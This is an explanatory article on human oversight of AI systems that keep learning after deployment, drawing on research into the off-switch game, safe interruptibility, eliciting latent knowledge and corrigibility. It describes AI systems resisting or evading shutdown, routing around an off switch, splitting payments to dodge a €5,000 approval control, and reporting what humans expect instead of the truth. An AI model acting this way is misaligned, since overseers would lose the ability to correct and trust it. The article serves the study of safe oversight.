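# Human oversight of AI systems that revise their internal models after deployment

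## How a deployed AI system can change

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the monitoring of AI systems by people, with or without the power to intervene. Most oversight methods assume that the system in use is the same one its developer tested before release. This assumption is less reliable for an AI system that keeps notes on its past work, or whose inner workings change as people use it, because such a system may behave differently after six months than it did in its tests. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote lecture at a machine-learning conference, points out that many techniques for evaluating AI systems and for aligning them (making them act as people intend) also assume a single static model.

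Deployment is the period after release testing when a system is in real use. In continual learning, the system changes during this period in response to its own experience.

### Where a system holds what it has learned

Most of the systems covered here are built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. *Teaching AI to learn*, an introductory article published by Transformer in January 2026, explains that the weights start out random and that training adjusts them gradually until the network responds to its inputs in a useful way.

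An internal model is what a system has learned about the world and uses to predict and decide. (The word "model" can also mean the network itself, as in "language model".) It is spread across the system's weights, stored memory and context. For example, an insurance company might use an AI assistant to sort incoming claims into those to pay, those that need more documents and those to pass to an investigator. The assistant's weights hold general knowledge, such as that pipes burst in frost or what a plumber's invoice looks like. Its stored memory, usually text files or a database that it can write to and search, holds what it has noted on the job, such as that a certain garage sends its invoices late. Its context is the text the network is currently processing: the claim, the company's instructions and the exchange so far with the employee handling the claim.

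These stores differ in how long they last. Samuel Knoche notes in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) that a context of 128,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model processes text) can hold a 300-page book, and that a model can pick up a new notation or writing style there from a handful of examples. But the model has no way to transfer what it learns from the context to its weights, so that learning is lost when the conversation ends. Knoche compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. Such patients rely on diaries and notebooks. An AI system with stored memory similarly loads its notes into the context at the start of a later conversation, while its weights stay the same.

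If the claims assistant begins to treat late invoices as suspicious, its supervisors can look for the reason in three places. One of them is the weights, which contain no text to read.

### Four levels of change

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) classifies systems by the part that changes. A frozen system carries nothing over from one query to the next. With in-context learning, information builds up within one session and is lost at the end. With storage-based learning, the system writes to an external store and draws on it in later sessions. Parameter-based learning changes the system's own parameters, mainly its weights, but the category also includes systems that rearrange their own components.

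One piece of notation describes all four. Let z be the system's internal state, meaning everything in the system that affects its next output: context, memories, weights and settings. Let x be an input, such as a claim. The system does not compute one fixed answer. It draws its output from a probability distribution,

p(· | z, x)

where the dot stands for any output the system could produce, and the bar means "given". After each turn the system arrives at a new state, which depends on the old state, the input x, the output y and whatever feedback r comes back from outside. With U for the update rule,

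z′ = U(z, x, y, r).

In a frozen system, the state z stays at its release value, z₀, so the output distribution depends only on the input. At the other levels, z changes, so the same question can get a different answer later.

Suppose the insurer keeps a test claim, a €2,400 bill for water damage with a plumber's invoice dated three weeks after the leak. At release, the assistant marks it for payment nine times in ten, so p(pay | z₀, x) = 0.9.

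If the assistant is frozen, the figure will still be 0.9 a year later, no matter which staff member submits the claim. The assistant's overall results can still get worse, because a hard winter, a new kind of policy or a new type of fraud may change the claims it receives. Supervisors need to distinguish this drift in the data from drift in the system.

Suppose the assistant now learns in context, and a claims handler corrects it several times over late invoices during one long morning session. By noon, z includes those corrections, and the test claim might go through only half the time if submitted in that session. The probability is still 0.9 for a colleague in a separate session, and for the same handler in a new session the next morning.

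If the assistant has storage that persists between sessions, it can save a note such as "late plumbers' invoices: ask for proof of date". The weights stay fixed, but the note enters the context of later sessions and keeps affecting how the assistant treats these invoices until someone deletes or amends it. How far the effect reaches depends on whether the company gives each user a separate store or has everyone share one. In a shared store, one handler's corrections change how the assistant treats claims for the whole office.

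At the parameter level, the corrections change the model's weights, and there need not be any written note. The figure for the test claim falls, and others may change too, since the same weights are used for every kind of claim. The assistant might become stricter about late paperwork for hospital bills and car repairs, even though nobody had corrected it on those. Neural networks also tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026), Fazl Barez warns that a system that learns aggressively in use might gradually lose its training to refuse harmful requests, because that training is stored in the same weights as its skills, with no barrier between them.

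Real systems combine the levels, and some methods fall under more than one. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a system searches a collection of documents and copies the relevant passages into its context. Pacchiardi and colleagues count this as storage, but in several versions the search index also changes over time, which they class as a parameter change.

The state z is difficult to interpret directly. It has a vast number of dimensions, most of which do not correspond to any recognisable behaviour, and the states of different systems have no common scale. The paper therefore condenses z into a behavioural profile, much as psychologists describe people by their traits rather than by everything that has happened to them. The profile summarises what the system can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities, such as honesty or a habit of refusing certain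 requests). As the state changes, the profile follows a trajectory. Copies of a released system start with the same profile but diverge because they encounter different users and tasks.

A profile leaves out some things that supervisors care about. It doesn't include individual facts that the system has come across and kept, such as a password or a customer's billing record. It also doesn't cover the system's tools and permissions. If the insurer lets its assistant issue payments directly, an error costs more than it did before, even though the assistant's traits are the same.

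A system's decisions can also affect its trajectory by changing the data it later learns from. Claimants who notice that short, confident descriptions get paid quickly will write more of them, and the assistant then learns from claims that its own decisions have shaped. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard this kind of feedback loop as more complex than learning from a steady stream of inputs the system cannot influence, and it makes a trajectory harder to forecast.

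In late 2026, in-context and storage-based learning are both in everyday use. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (Grush, 2026) describes memory across conversations as a feature of all three chatbots. Learning in the weights is still mainly a research topic. *The sleep framework*, in which Google Research proposed a method for it on 27 October 2026, describes language models after deployment as "largely static". There are narrow exceptions, such as a code-completion model that the company Cursor updates several times a day. But Lawfare, a site on law and security, reported early in 2026 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use.

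Commercial pressure favours more learning at every level. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a 2026 issue of an industry newsletter, counts more than 20 start-ups built around some form of continual learning. It attributes the interest mostly to maintenance problems. When a frozen system makes a mistake, someone patches its instructions, but the same kind of mistake eventually comes back. The newsletter expects stored memories and revised instructions to spread first, because they are cheap and people can inspect and reverse them. It argues that companies will want answers about privacy, bad or malicious feedback, and how to return to an earlier state before they let a model's weights change routinely.

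### Legible and bounded updates

For supervisors, an update's level matters less than whether people can read the update and whether anything limits how far it can change the system. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay on AI agents that learn in use, discusses these two properties and argues that all the risks it covers become much more severe when updates are both unreadable and unlimited.

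A legible update is a change that people can read directly. One example is the note about plumbers' invoices, which a supervisor can find, evaluate, and delete if it isn't sensible. Software can also screen stored text like this. According to the essay, this has an advantage over filtering incoming data, because it checks what the system retained and not just what it encountered. People can't read or delete an opaque update, such as a small adjustment to each of several million weights, in the same way.

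A bounded update keeps the system within a set distance of the version that evaluators tested. Without a bound, the system can drift arbitrarily far from that version, and the release tests gradually become less useful. The insurer might try to impose a bound by rerunning a few hundred test claims every night and suspending learning whenever the share marked for payment has moved by more than five percentage points. This would limit change on claims like those in the test set, but would not guarantee any limit on other kinds of claims.

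A small training update can cause a large change in behaviour. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes language models that pass conventional tests of safety, honesty and privacy, then become misaligned after a single harmless-looking training update. The researchers built the models to behave this way, so the result does not show how often ordinary models would. The paper also proves more generally that testing only a model's visible responses cannot guarantee how it will behave after an update. Anyone setting a limit on change must therefore specify what is being limited, because a limit on how far the weights may move gives less assurance than a limit on behaviour.

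Both properties come in degrees, and neither follows automatically from the level of learning. Researchers can sometimes interpret a change in weights, and stored memory can be hard to see. In June 2026, OpenAI launched a new version of a process it calls dreaming, which builds up memories from a user's conversations without being asked. Users review these memories on a summary page, but Caswell (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that the page does not show everything. An insurer whose assistant had this kind of memory would be supervising it from a partial summary of its notes. A system could also keep its memories in a numerical form that it reads and writes without producing any text, which would make them about as opaque as weights.

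Even when a note is in plain English, such as *Ask for proof of date*, someone has to test the assistant to find out whether it will apply the rule to hospital bills and how it will weigh the rule against an instruction to pay small claims fast. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* favours text overall but acknowledges that files are easy to copy, so a bad habit that a system has stored as text can spread to other systems more easily than a change in weights could.

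### Learning and replacement

A deployed system can also change when its developer replaces it with a new version. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count such releases as continual learning. They also exclude one-off fine-tuning, in which a user or developer trains a model further on chosen examples. Neither involves the system continuously adapting by itself.

In an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article, Barez uses an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot to compare the usual release cycle with continual learning. In the usual cycle, people use a frozen CodeBot for months while the developers collect feedback, then train, evaluate and release a second version. Under continual learning, the weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. Barez notes that by the sixth month, the model has different weights from the one that evaluators examined, and the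 process has no built-in step for examining it again.

A new version has a release date, and the developer can test it as a single system before anyone depends on it. The old version usually still exists if the new one performs poorly. A system that learns by itself has none of these features unless someone designs them in, and there may soon be as many variants as users. The distinction is less clear when a developer retrains a model on recent usage and releases the result every few hours.

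The two kinds of change affect the people who work with the system in similar ways, though. A claims handler may spend a year learning which cases the assistant gets wrong, and that knowledge goes out of date whether the company replaces the assistant overnight or the assistant gradually changes on its own. Release tests go out of date in the same way. The proof in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* concerns what happens after an update, and it applies whether a developer or the system itself initiated the update. Evidence about version changes is therefore relevant to learning systems too, although a version change is usually easier to deal with because people know it has happened.

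### Oversight, control and what supervisors need

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, two terms that writers on AI often use interchangeably. Control uses technical and managerial means, before or during operation, to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the event, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, correct them, or give people a reason to avoid future ones. The paper calls the two together supervision.

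At the insurer, software that blocks any payment above €5,000 until a person approves it is a form of control. A monthly review of a sample of decisions and a claimant's right to appeal are forms of oversight. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm needs some form of control behind it. For example, an alarm that detects an unusual run of refusals prevents nothing if nobody can stop the assistant. Laws and official guidelines, including the European Union's AI Act, tend to call all of this "human oversight". That broad sense, which covers monitoring with or without the power to intervene, suits a changing system well enough, as long as one checks in each case which powers the people involved actually have.

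Manheim and Homewood describe arrangements in which a person approves decisions that a computer has in effect already made, which only makes the process look supervised. A handler who confirms several hundred of an AI assistant's decisions a day may be in that position even if the assistant never changes.

Learning makes both parts of supervision, control and oversight, more difficult. According to control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, control requires a known system and enough feedback from it. The €5,000 rule easily meets this requirement because it restricts the action regardless of what the assistant has learned. A rule that sends staff only the kinds of claim the assistant used to get wrong depends on the assistant not changing. Oversight requires people to understand the system well enough to recognise a failure. Manheim and Homewood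 say this includes understanding its inputs and outputs, its design, how its parts interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. Staff can acquire that understanding of a frozen assistant once and keep it, but they have to keep updating their understanding of one that learns.

People who supervise such a system need to be able to understand it, anticipate it and override it. Understanding the claims assistant means knowing what it has learned and why it sorts a claim as it does today, which may not be why it did so in the spring. Anticipating it means having a fair idea of how the next few thousand claims will change it before they arrive, while there is still time to act. Overriding it means disregarding, reversing or stopping what it does, and also undoing what it has learned. If a handler moves a wrongly refused claim back to the payment queue, that corrects one decision,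 but the note or the change in the weights that produced the refusal is still there when the next claim comes in.

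## Theory: human authority when a system's concepts change

An instruction to pay honest claims quickly depends on which claims the assistant classes as honest. A system that learns may split such a category into three, merge two that its supervisors keep apart, or start predicting events with concepts people have no word for. An ontology is the set of concepts a system or person uses to describe the world. Since at least 2011, theorists have asked how a change of ontology affects a system's goal, and whether people can still question the system and switch it off afterwards. Most of their results concern idealised agents that pursue an explicit numerical goal. Language models have no such goal written down, so the results show what can go wrong and under which assumptions it doesn't, but not how often it happens in practice.

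### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

A utility function gives each possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. It can refer only to states in the agent's model of the world, so if the agent changes its model, the function may refer to things the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). One of his examples is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a set temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. The agent faces this problem if it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

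De Blanc's remedy is a map, φ, from the new model back to the old one. For each new state s, φ gives the probability that s corresponds to each old state o. The value of s is then the average of the old values U(o), weighted by those probabilities:

V(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o)

To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map from old states to new ones and looks for the pair that lets each model best stand in for the other. If a state in the new model is translated into old terms, the old model is used to predict what an action will do, and the prediction is translated back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict the same observations. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and picks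 the maps that minimize the total.

De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model of a corridor has four locations and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations. In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's program matched the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one and split the new middle location about equally between the old corridor's two inner locations. The agent therefore still heads for the right-hand end, which is surely what its designer would want. But the right-hand end exists in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the second location from the left, the same mapping would have given the new middle location a value of about 0.5, and it is hard to say whether the designer would agree with that.

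The stakes are higher in a hospital. Suppose a system that advises on patients' care has a model with two states, "stable", worth 1, and "unstable", worth 0. With experience it learns to recognise a third, in which a patient is losing blood but still has normal blood pressure because the heart is beating faster to compensate. This state resembles each of the old ones in some respects, and φ assigns it half to each:

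V(third state) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5

Doctors would call the third state an emergency, since a patient in it can collapse with little warning. The system rates it halfway between "unstable" and "stable". It therefore gives the same value to leaving a patient in this state as to an even chance of "stable" or "unstable", and it counts a treatment that moves patients from "unstable" into the third state as half a cure.

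The arithmetic is correct and the new model predicts better than the old one, but φ depends only on how the two models predict. De Blanc requires that φ follow from the models' structure and that the labels on the states make no difference, so the calculation reflects what doctors care about only through the two numbers they gave at the start. A doctor could quickly correct the value of the third state, but only after learning that the state exists.

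De Blanc's fuller proposal is to translate the goal before deployment. The programmer would specify a family of possible models, and the agent would start with a utility function for each. People could then check the translations in advance, but this doesn't help with concepts that nobody foresaw. He also considers defining the goal by the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because builders care about what happens in the world, and an agent with such a goal may manipulate its inputs. He describes his method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes intractable for large models.

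### Asking the system what it has learned

Supervisors who cannot follow a system's new concepts might train it to answer questions in their own. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine why this could fail. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a complicated security system. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan, and people approve the plans whose forecasts look good. They would approve a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leaves a convincing picture in front of the camera. Yet to forecast what the camera will show, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

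The natural response is to train a reporter, an additional part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, for instance, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and reports whether it lies inside the vault. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that belief. In the training cases people's beliefs are correct, so the two reporters give identical answers and training does not evidently favor the translator. Their answers differ on plans too sophisticated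 for people to follow, which are the cases where supervisors need the reporter.

In the hospital, a human simulator given a chart with normal blood pressure would report that the bleeding patient is stable, because a nurse reading the chart would think so. A direct translator has the relevant information, but neither "stable" nor "unstable" conveys it, so even an honest answer to the old question may mislead.

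Further learning affects the two reporters differently. A translator is specific to the way one network represents the world. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that decides whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether the 38th and 187th quantities in the predictor are equal. If learning changes what those quantities stand for, the translator's answers become meaningless. A human simulator uses only the predicted video, so its answers stay consistent as long as the network represents video in the same way. Supervisors who judged reporters by how consistent their answers were over time would therefore wrongly favour the simulator. They could detect a broken translator by asking it easy questions, and then retrain it. But a working translator and a simulator answer easy questions equally well, so each retraining could produce a simulator instead.

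Christiano and colleagues consider using this difference to penalise any reporter that works with many different predictors. They find that a reporter could avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor, simulating the human when the description matches, and giving nonsense answers when it doesn't. *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the original report by the Alignment Research Center, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. This also fails, because a reporter can use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

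A penalty on complicated reporters should favour the translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. This works only while the system's own model is fairly small. As the system learns and its concepts become less like human ones, the translator has to become more complicated. It can become more complicated than the simulator, whose complexity stays the same because it depends on how people think.

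All of these are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible network on which it fails, even an unlikely one. They think language models may mostly use the same concepts as people, and they doubt that an AI will model the world using some alien physics. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which parts of a network's computation don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise.

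### The off-switch game

If supervisors can neither check a system's goal nor trust its answers, they can still try to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a system would have reason to let them. In the game, a robot is trying to serve a human but is unsure whether an action's value to the human, U, is positive or negative. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off (for a value of 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

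A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the expected, or average, value given the robot's beliefs. Without the human, the best the robot can do is max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, because the human's decision carries information about U, and free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. It is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad result.

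Suppose the action is worth +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad. The table shows the expected value of each choice at two levels of confidence. It also covers the case of a human who makes the right decision 95% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
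| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The 0.55 comes from 0.6 × 0.95, for good actions that the human allows, minus 0.4 × 0.05, for bad actions that the human mistakenly allows. At 60% confidence, the robot does much better by deferring, even to a fallible human. Once it has learned enough to be 99% confident, it does better by acting at once and no longer has a reason to defer, even though the human is as reliable as before.

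With these payoffs, if the robot's confidence is p and the human is right with probability q, acting is worth 2p − 1 and deferring is worth p + q − 1, so deferring is better only when q is greater than p. Making bad actions more harmful raises the confidence at which the robot does better by acting, but doesn't eliminate that threshold. If a bad action has a payoff of −10 instead of −1, deferring is still better at 99% confidence but stops being better at about 99.5%.

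Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and its slope π′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to that value. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. As evidence accumulates, σ² shrinks and the first term goes to zero. The second term remains as long as the human sometimes overrules good decisions. A robot that is certain of U has reason to defer only if the human is perfectly rational. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* extends the solution to any pattern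 of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers who kept it permanently unsure would make it less useful. The loss from extra uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

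Within the game, a well-calibrated robot that stops deferring benefits the human, since acting earns 0.98 on average and deferring earns 0.94. The danger is unjustified confidence. If the robot is 99% confident in actions of which only 60% are good, it acts at once and earns 0.2 on average, where deferring would have earned 0.55. The hospital system could be in this position if it had mapped a new kind of patient onto the wrong old category, and its confidence would not reveal the mistake.

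Oversight also depends on what each side can observe. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human sees everything the robot sees. In one example, an assistant has to delete files on a computer that runs either an old or a new operating system. Only the user knows which system it is, and only the assistant knows which one its code suits. Running old code on the new system does little harm, but running new code on the old system crashes the computer. If the assistant always asks first, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff is 1.75, so the best arrangement leaves the user out of half the decisions even though the user is perfectly rational.

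Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI which observes everything the human observes never needs to defer. A system with months of stored experience comes closer to that position than a frozen one, at least in its own line of work. Giving the human more information does not reliably fix this, since Garber and colleagues construct cases in which it makes the AI defer less.

### Errors in the model, and what remains after learning

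The argument for deference assumes that the robot starts with sound beliefs about the human's goal. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can make a robot ignore human advice. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a system infers people's goals from their behaviour.) In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value the risky action will have and advises accordingly. In one game out of ten, a wrong sign in the code makes the robot score the disaster as +54. Both results of the risky action then look better than 1, so the robot takes it whatever the human recommends. The disaster occurs in 5% of games and lowers the average payoff by 2.5 per game, which is more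 than all the other games can add to it.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the robot's faulty score for carrying on is higher than its score for stopping. When Carey makes the robot always shut down on command, the average result rises to 0.9. But the faulty robot takes a detour around the point where the switch operates if one exists. One proposed repair is to give the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing. In Carey's game, this works if the detour slightly reduces the robot's reward but fails if the detour slightly increases it.

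Another of Carey's examples concerns designs that let a system act alone only after it has shown that it can predict its supervisor's choices. Carey supposes that the supervisor always picks the better of two actions, but that the system's model treats the two as the same. The system's predictions then appear perfect under its own model, so it passes the test and from then on always performs the worse action. If the better action was to shut down, it will permanently ignore shutdown commands. A learning system that merged two categories after release could fail in the same way even if its original code had no errors. Carey proposes a shutdown module that is small and simple enough for people to verify and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. He also proposes designing the system so that it has no incentive to remove or avoid the module.

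Even a system with a sound model may lose its reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If it had other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. This possibility is central to the problem of fully updated deference. A system that is unsure what people want has a reason to observe them, but once it has learned all it can from observation, it learns nothing new from their objections.

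Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the resulting dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised the problem, and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which favours building uncertain systems. In its example, an AI has the goal of covering the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The AI has a reason to ask people about colours, but no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips.

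Defenders of the uncertain design reply that a system which has learned what people want no longer needs an off switch. Critics can accept this and still want the switch in case the learning went wrong. The dispute is therefore about whether a learning process can be relied on to arrive at the right goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round (2026)* identifies one obstacle, which is that the same choice can fit more than one aim. Suppose a doctor with one aim would always order a blood test, while a doctor with another aim would be equally happy with a blood test or a scan. A system that starts with even odds and sees the doctor order a blood test can raise the probability of the first aim to two thirds but no higher, however rational the doctor is.

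*The Veto Variable (2026)* conjectures that in practice most AI agents will treat their goals as settled, so the argument from uncertainty will seldom apply. It also presents rival views, including Paul Christiano's suggestion that training that rewards deference could make deference a stable trait, whatever the system believes about its goal.

### Interruptions as lessons

The off-switch game lasts for a single decision, but a system that keeps learning also learns from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The operator only wants to keep the robot dry, but the robot's data make going out look less rewarding than sorting indoors, so it learns to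 stay in.

Whether this happens depends on how the learning rule values what comes next. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Both keep a table of estimates of each action's value in each situation. After every step, they adjust the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of what comes next. For that value, Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, whereas Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, even if the operator forces it on the robot.

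Suppose each box is a separate job and a reward one step away counts at nine tenths of its value. Walking outside earns nothing, but it lets the robot earn 1 at the next step. Q-learning values the walk at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than the 0.6 for staying indoors, so the robot keeps going out however often the operator stops it. Sarsa averages the successful and interrupted trips, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the robot stays indoors.

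Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property but Sarsa does not. Sarsa gains the property if it updates its table using an action drawn from its own uninterrupted behaviour instead of the one the operator imposed. They also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any computable deterministic environment. This result answers the claim that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist interruption.

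These results are closely relevant to continual learning. People can simply add the interruption mechanism to a system that has finished learning, but Orseau and Armstrong write that "the real issue arises when the agent is constantly learning and adapting". But their conditions are demanding. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require a finite set of situations, each reachable from every other, and a robot that keeps trying every action indefinitely. The interruption mechanism must therefore let the robot carry on some of the time at first, and it becomes fully reliable only in the limit. The designers must also have given the robot a correct reward from the start. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the approach extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without a table of values and include the reinforcement learning that developers commonly use on language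 models.

The theorems also do not cover a system that learns by writing notes. The insurer's assistant might record that payments above €5,000 wait for approval while two smaller payments go through immediately. It would have learned to avoid an interruption without any change to its weights. A supervisor who read the note could delete it, however.

### Building deference in

In this literature, a system is corrigible if it lets people correct it, modify it or shut it down. Recent work tries to achieve this without relying on the system's uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) starts with five criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. These include that a system should shut down when asked, should not try to prevent or cause its own shutdown, and should pass these traits on to any system it creates. Nayebi proves that no single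 reward function can satisfy all five criteria in every environment of a broad class. In these environments, the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its reward, and some states that people consider catastrophic earn a positive reward.

His alternative is to score the system separately on five things, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are so far apart that no success at the task can make up for a failure higher on the list. In a single round, such a system always waits for the human, however confident it is that the human is wrong. At 99% confidence, it would accept 0.94 instead of the 0.98 it could have had, to keep the human in charge.

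Nayebi also allows for scores that the system has learned imperfectly. In a single round, the probability of a safety failure rises at most in proportion to the error. The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. Its conditions can all hold only if the system discounts the future so steeply that a reward one step ahead counts for less than a ninth as much as an immediate one. The bound on failure also contains a multiplier that grows with every step. At a discount factor of 0.1, it is 11 for two steps and 11,111 for five. For a system that works for months, the bound is almost uninformative unless the errors are extraordinarily small.

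A further difficulty is that the safety scores themselves depend on an ontology. Nayebi defines a truthful message as one that holds in the current state of the world, given a fixed set of possible states. If the system moves to a model with different states, someone has to translate "true", "irreversible" and "off switch" into it, so de Blanc's problem returns and now affects the highest-priority scores. Nayebi expects designers to hard-wire the five scores and have every successor system inherit them unchanged, but what the formulas refer to could still change.

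Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether a system that someone has modified in arbitrary ways will ever violate corrigibility. He considers an agent that runs a computer program and violates corrigibility only if the program eventually stops. A procedure that could judge every such agent could also tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. People can still prove that a particular, suitably simple system is safe. Nayebi also shows that checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, but the resulting certificate covers only those steps, so supervisors of a system that keeps learning would have to renew it. Even a perfectly corrigible system need not do any good. His proof that people benefit assumes a vigilant human who switches the system off whenever, on the available information, stopping is better than continuing, and a nurse who had never heard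 of the third patient state could not be vigilant about it.

*The Law of Stop (2026)* is more doubtful about relying on the system itself. It reviews three theorems by Elliott Thornley, according to which agents that meet modest-looking rationality conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. Traits that make an agent useful, such as patience, can strengthen this incentive. The paper also discusses Vincent Conitzer's proposal to build agents whose main goal is to be switched off. It concludes that assurance has to come from outside the system, through permissions that limit what it can do and safeguards that don't need its cooperation. The insurer's block on payments above €5,000 is of this type, though an assistant that had learned to split payments could get round it.

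*Revisiting the shutdown problem (2026)* relaxes the demand instead. It requires an agent to comply with shutdown requests in specified circumstances, since people may want different behaviour in different situations, and it lets the agent encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. This requirement is easier to satisfy, but people have to describe the circumstances in advance, using only concepts they already have.

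### When the values themselves change

In de Blanc's problem, the agent tries to keep its goal and has to work out what that goal means in new terms. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the 2026 essay that distinguishes legible from opaque updates, considers agents that revise the goal itself. It uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for the process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The standard human example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, valuing promises and loyalties only insofar as they increase welfare. Such a change can lead someone to care about animals, but also to reach conclusions that almost everyone would find appalling, such as killing people to end suffering.

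The essay predicts that reflection on goals will start this process, and gives several reasons why a learning agent would reflect. Its goals may conflict, as when being helpful to a user means being less than honest, and it may resolve the conflict by ranking one goal above the other. It may have to work out what people would endorse when their preferences are unclear. Developers may also encourage reflection deliberately. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, expresses the hope that Claude will examine its values and find that it endorses them.

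A change in ontology can also trigger a change in values, as it did for the philosopher Derek Parfit. He concluded that personal identity consists of nothing beyond psychological continuity, and then argued that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people's. An AI that valued conscious welfare might similarly come to think that consciousness, as people ordinarily understand it, does not exist. It could go on valuing the everyday notion, attach the value to something else, or conclude that nothing matters. Under de Blanc's method, the choice would depend on predictive fit, but nothing in the essay suggests that a reflecting agent would choose that way.

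An agent with stored memory can keep the conclusions it reaches by reflecting, and copies that share a memory can pick them up from one another. In the off-switch game, an agent has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain of its goal, and reflection could make it more certain without any new evidence from people.

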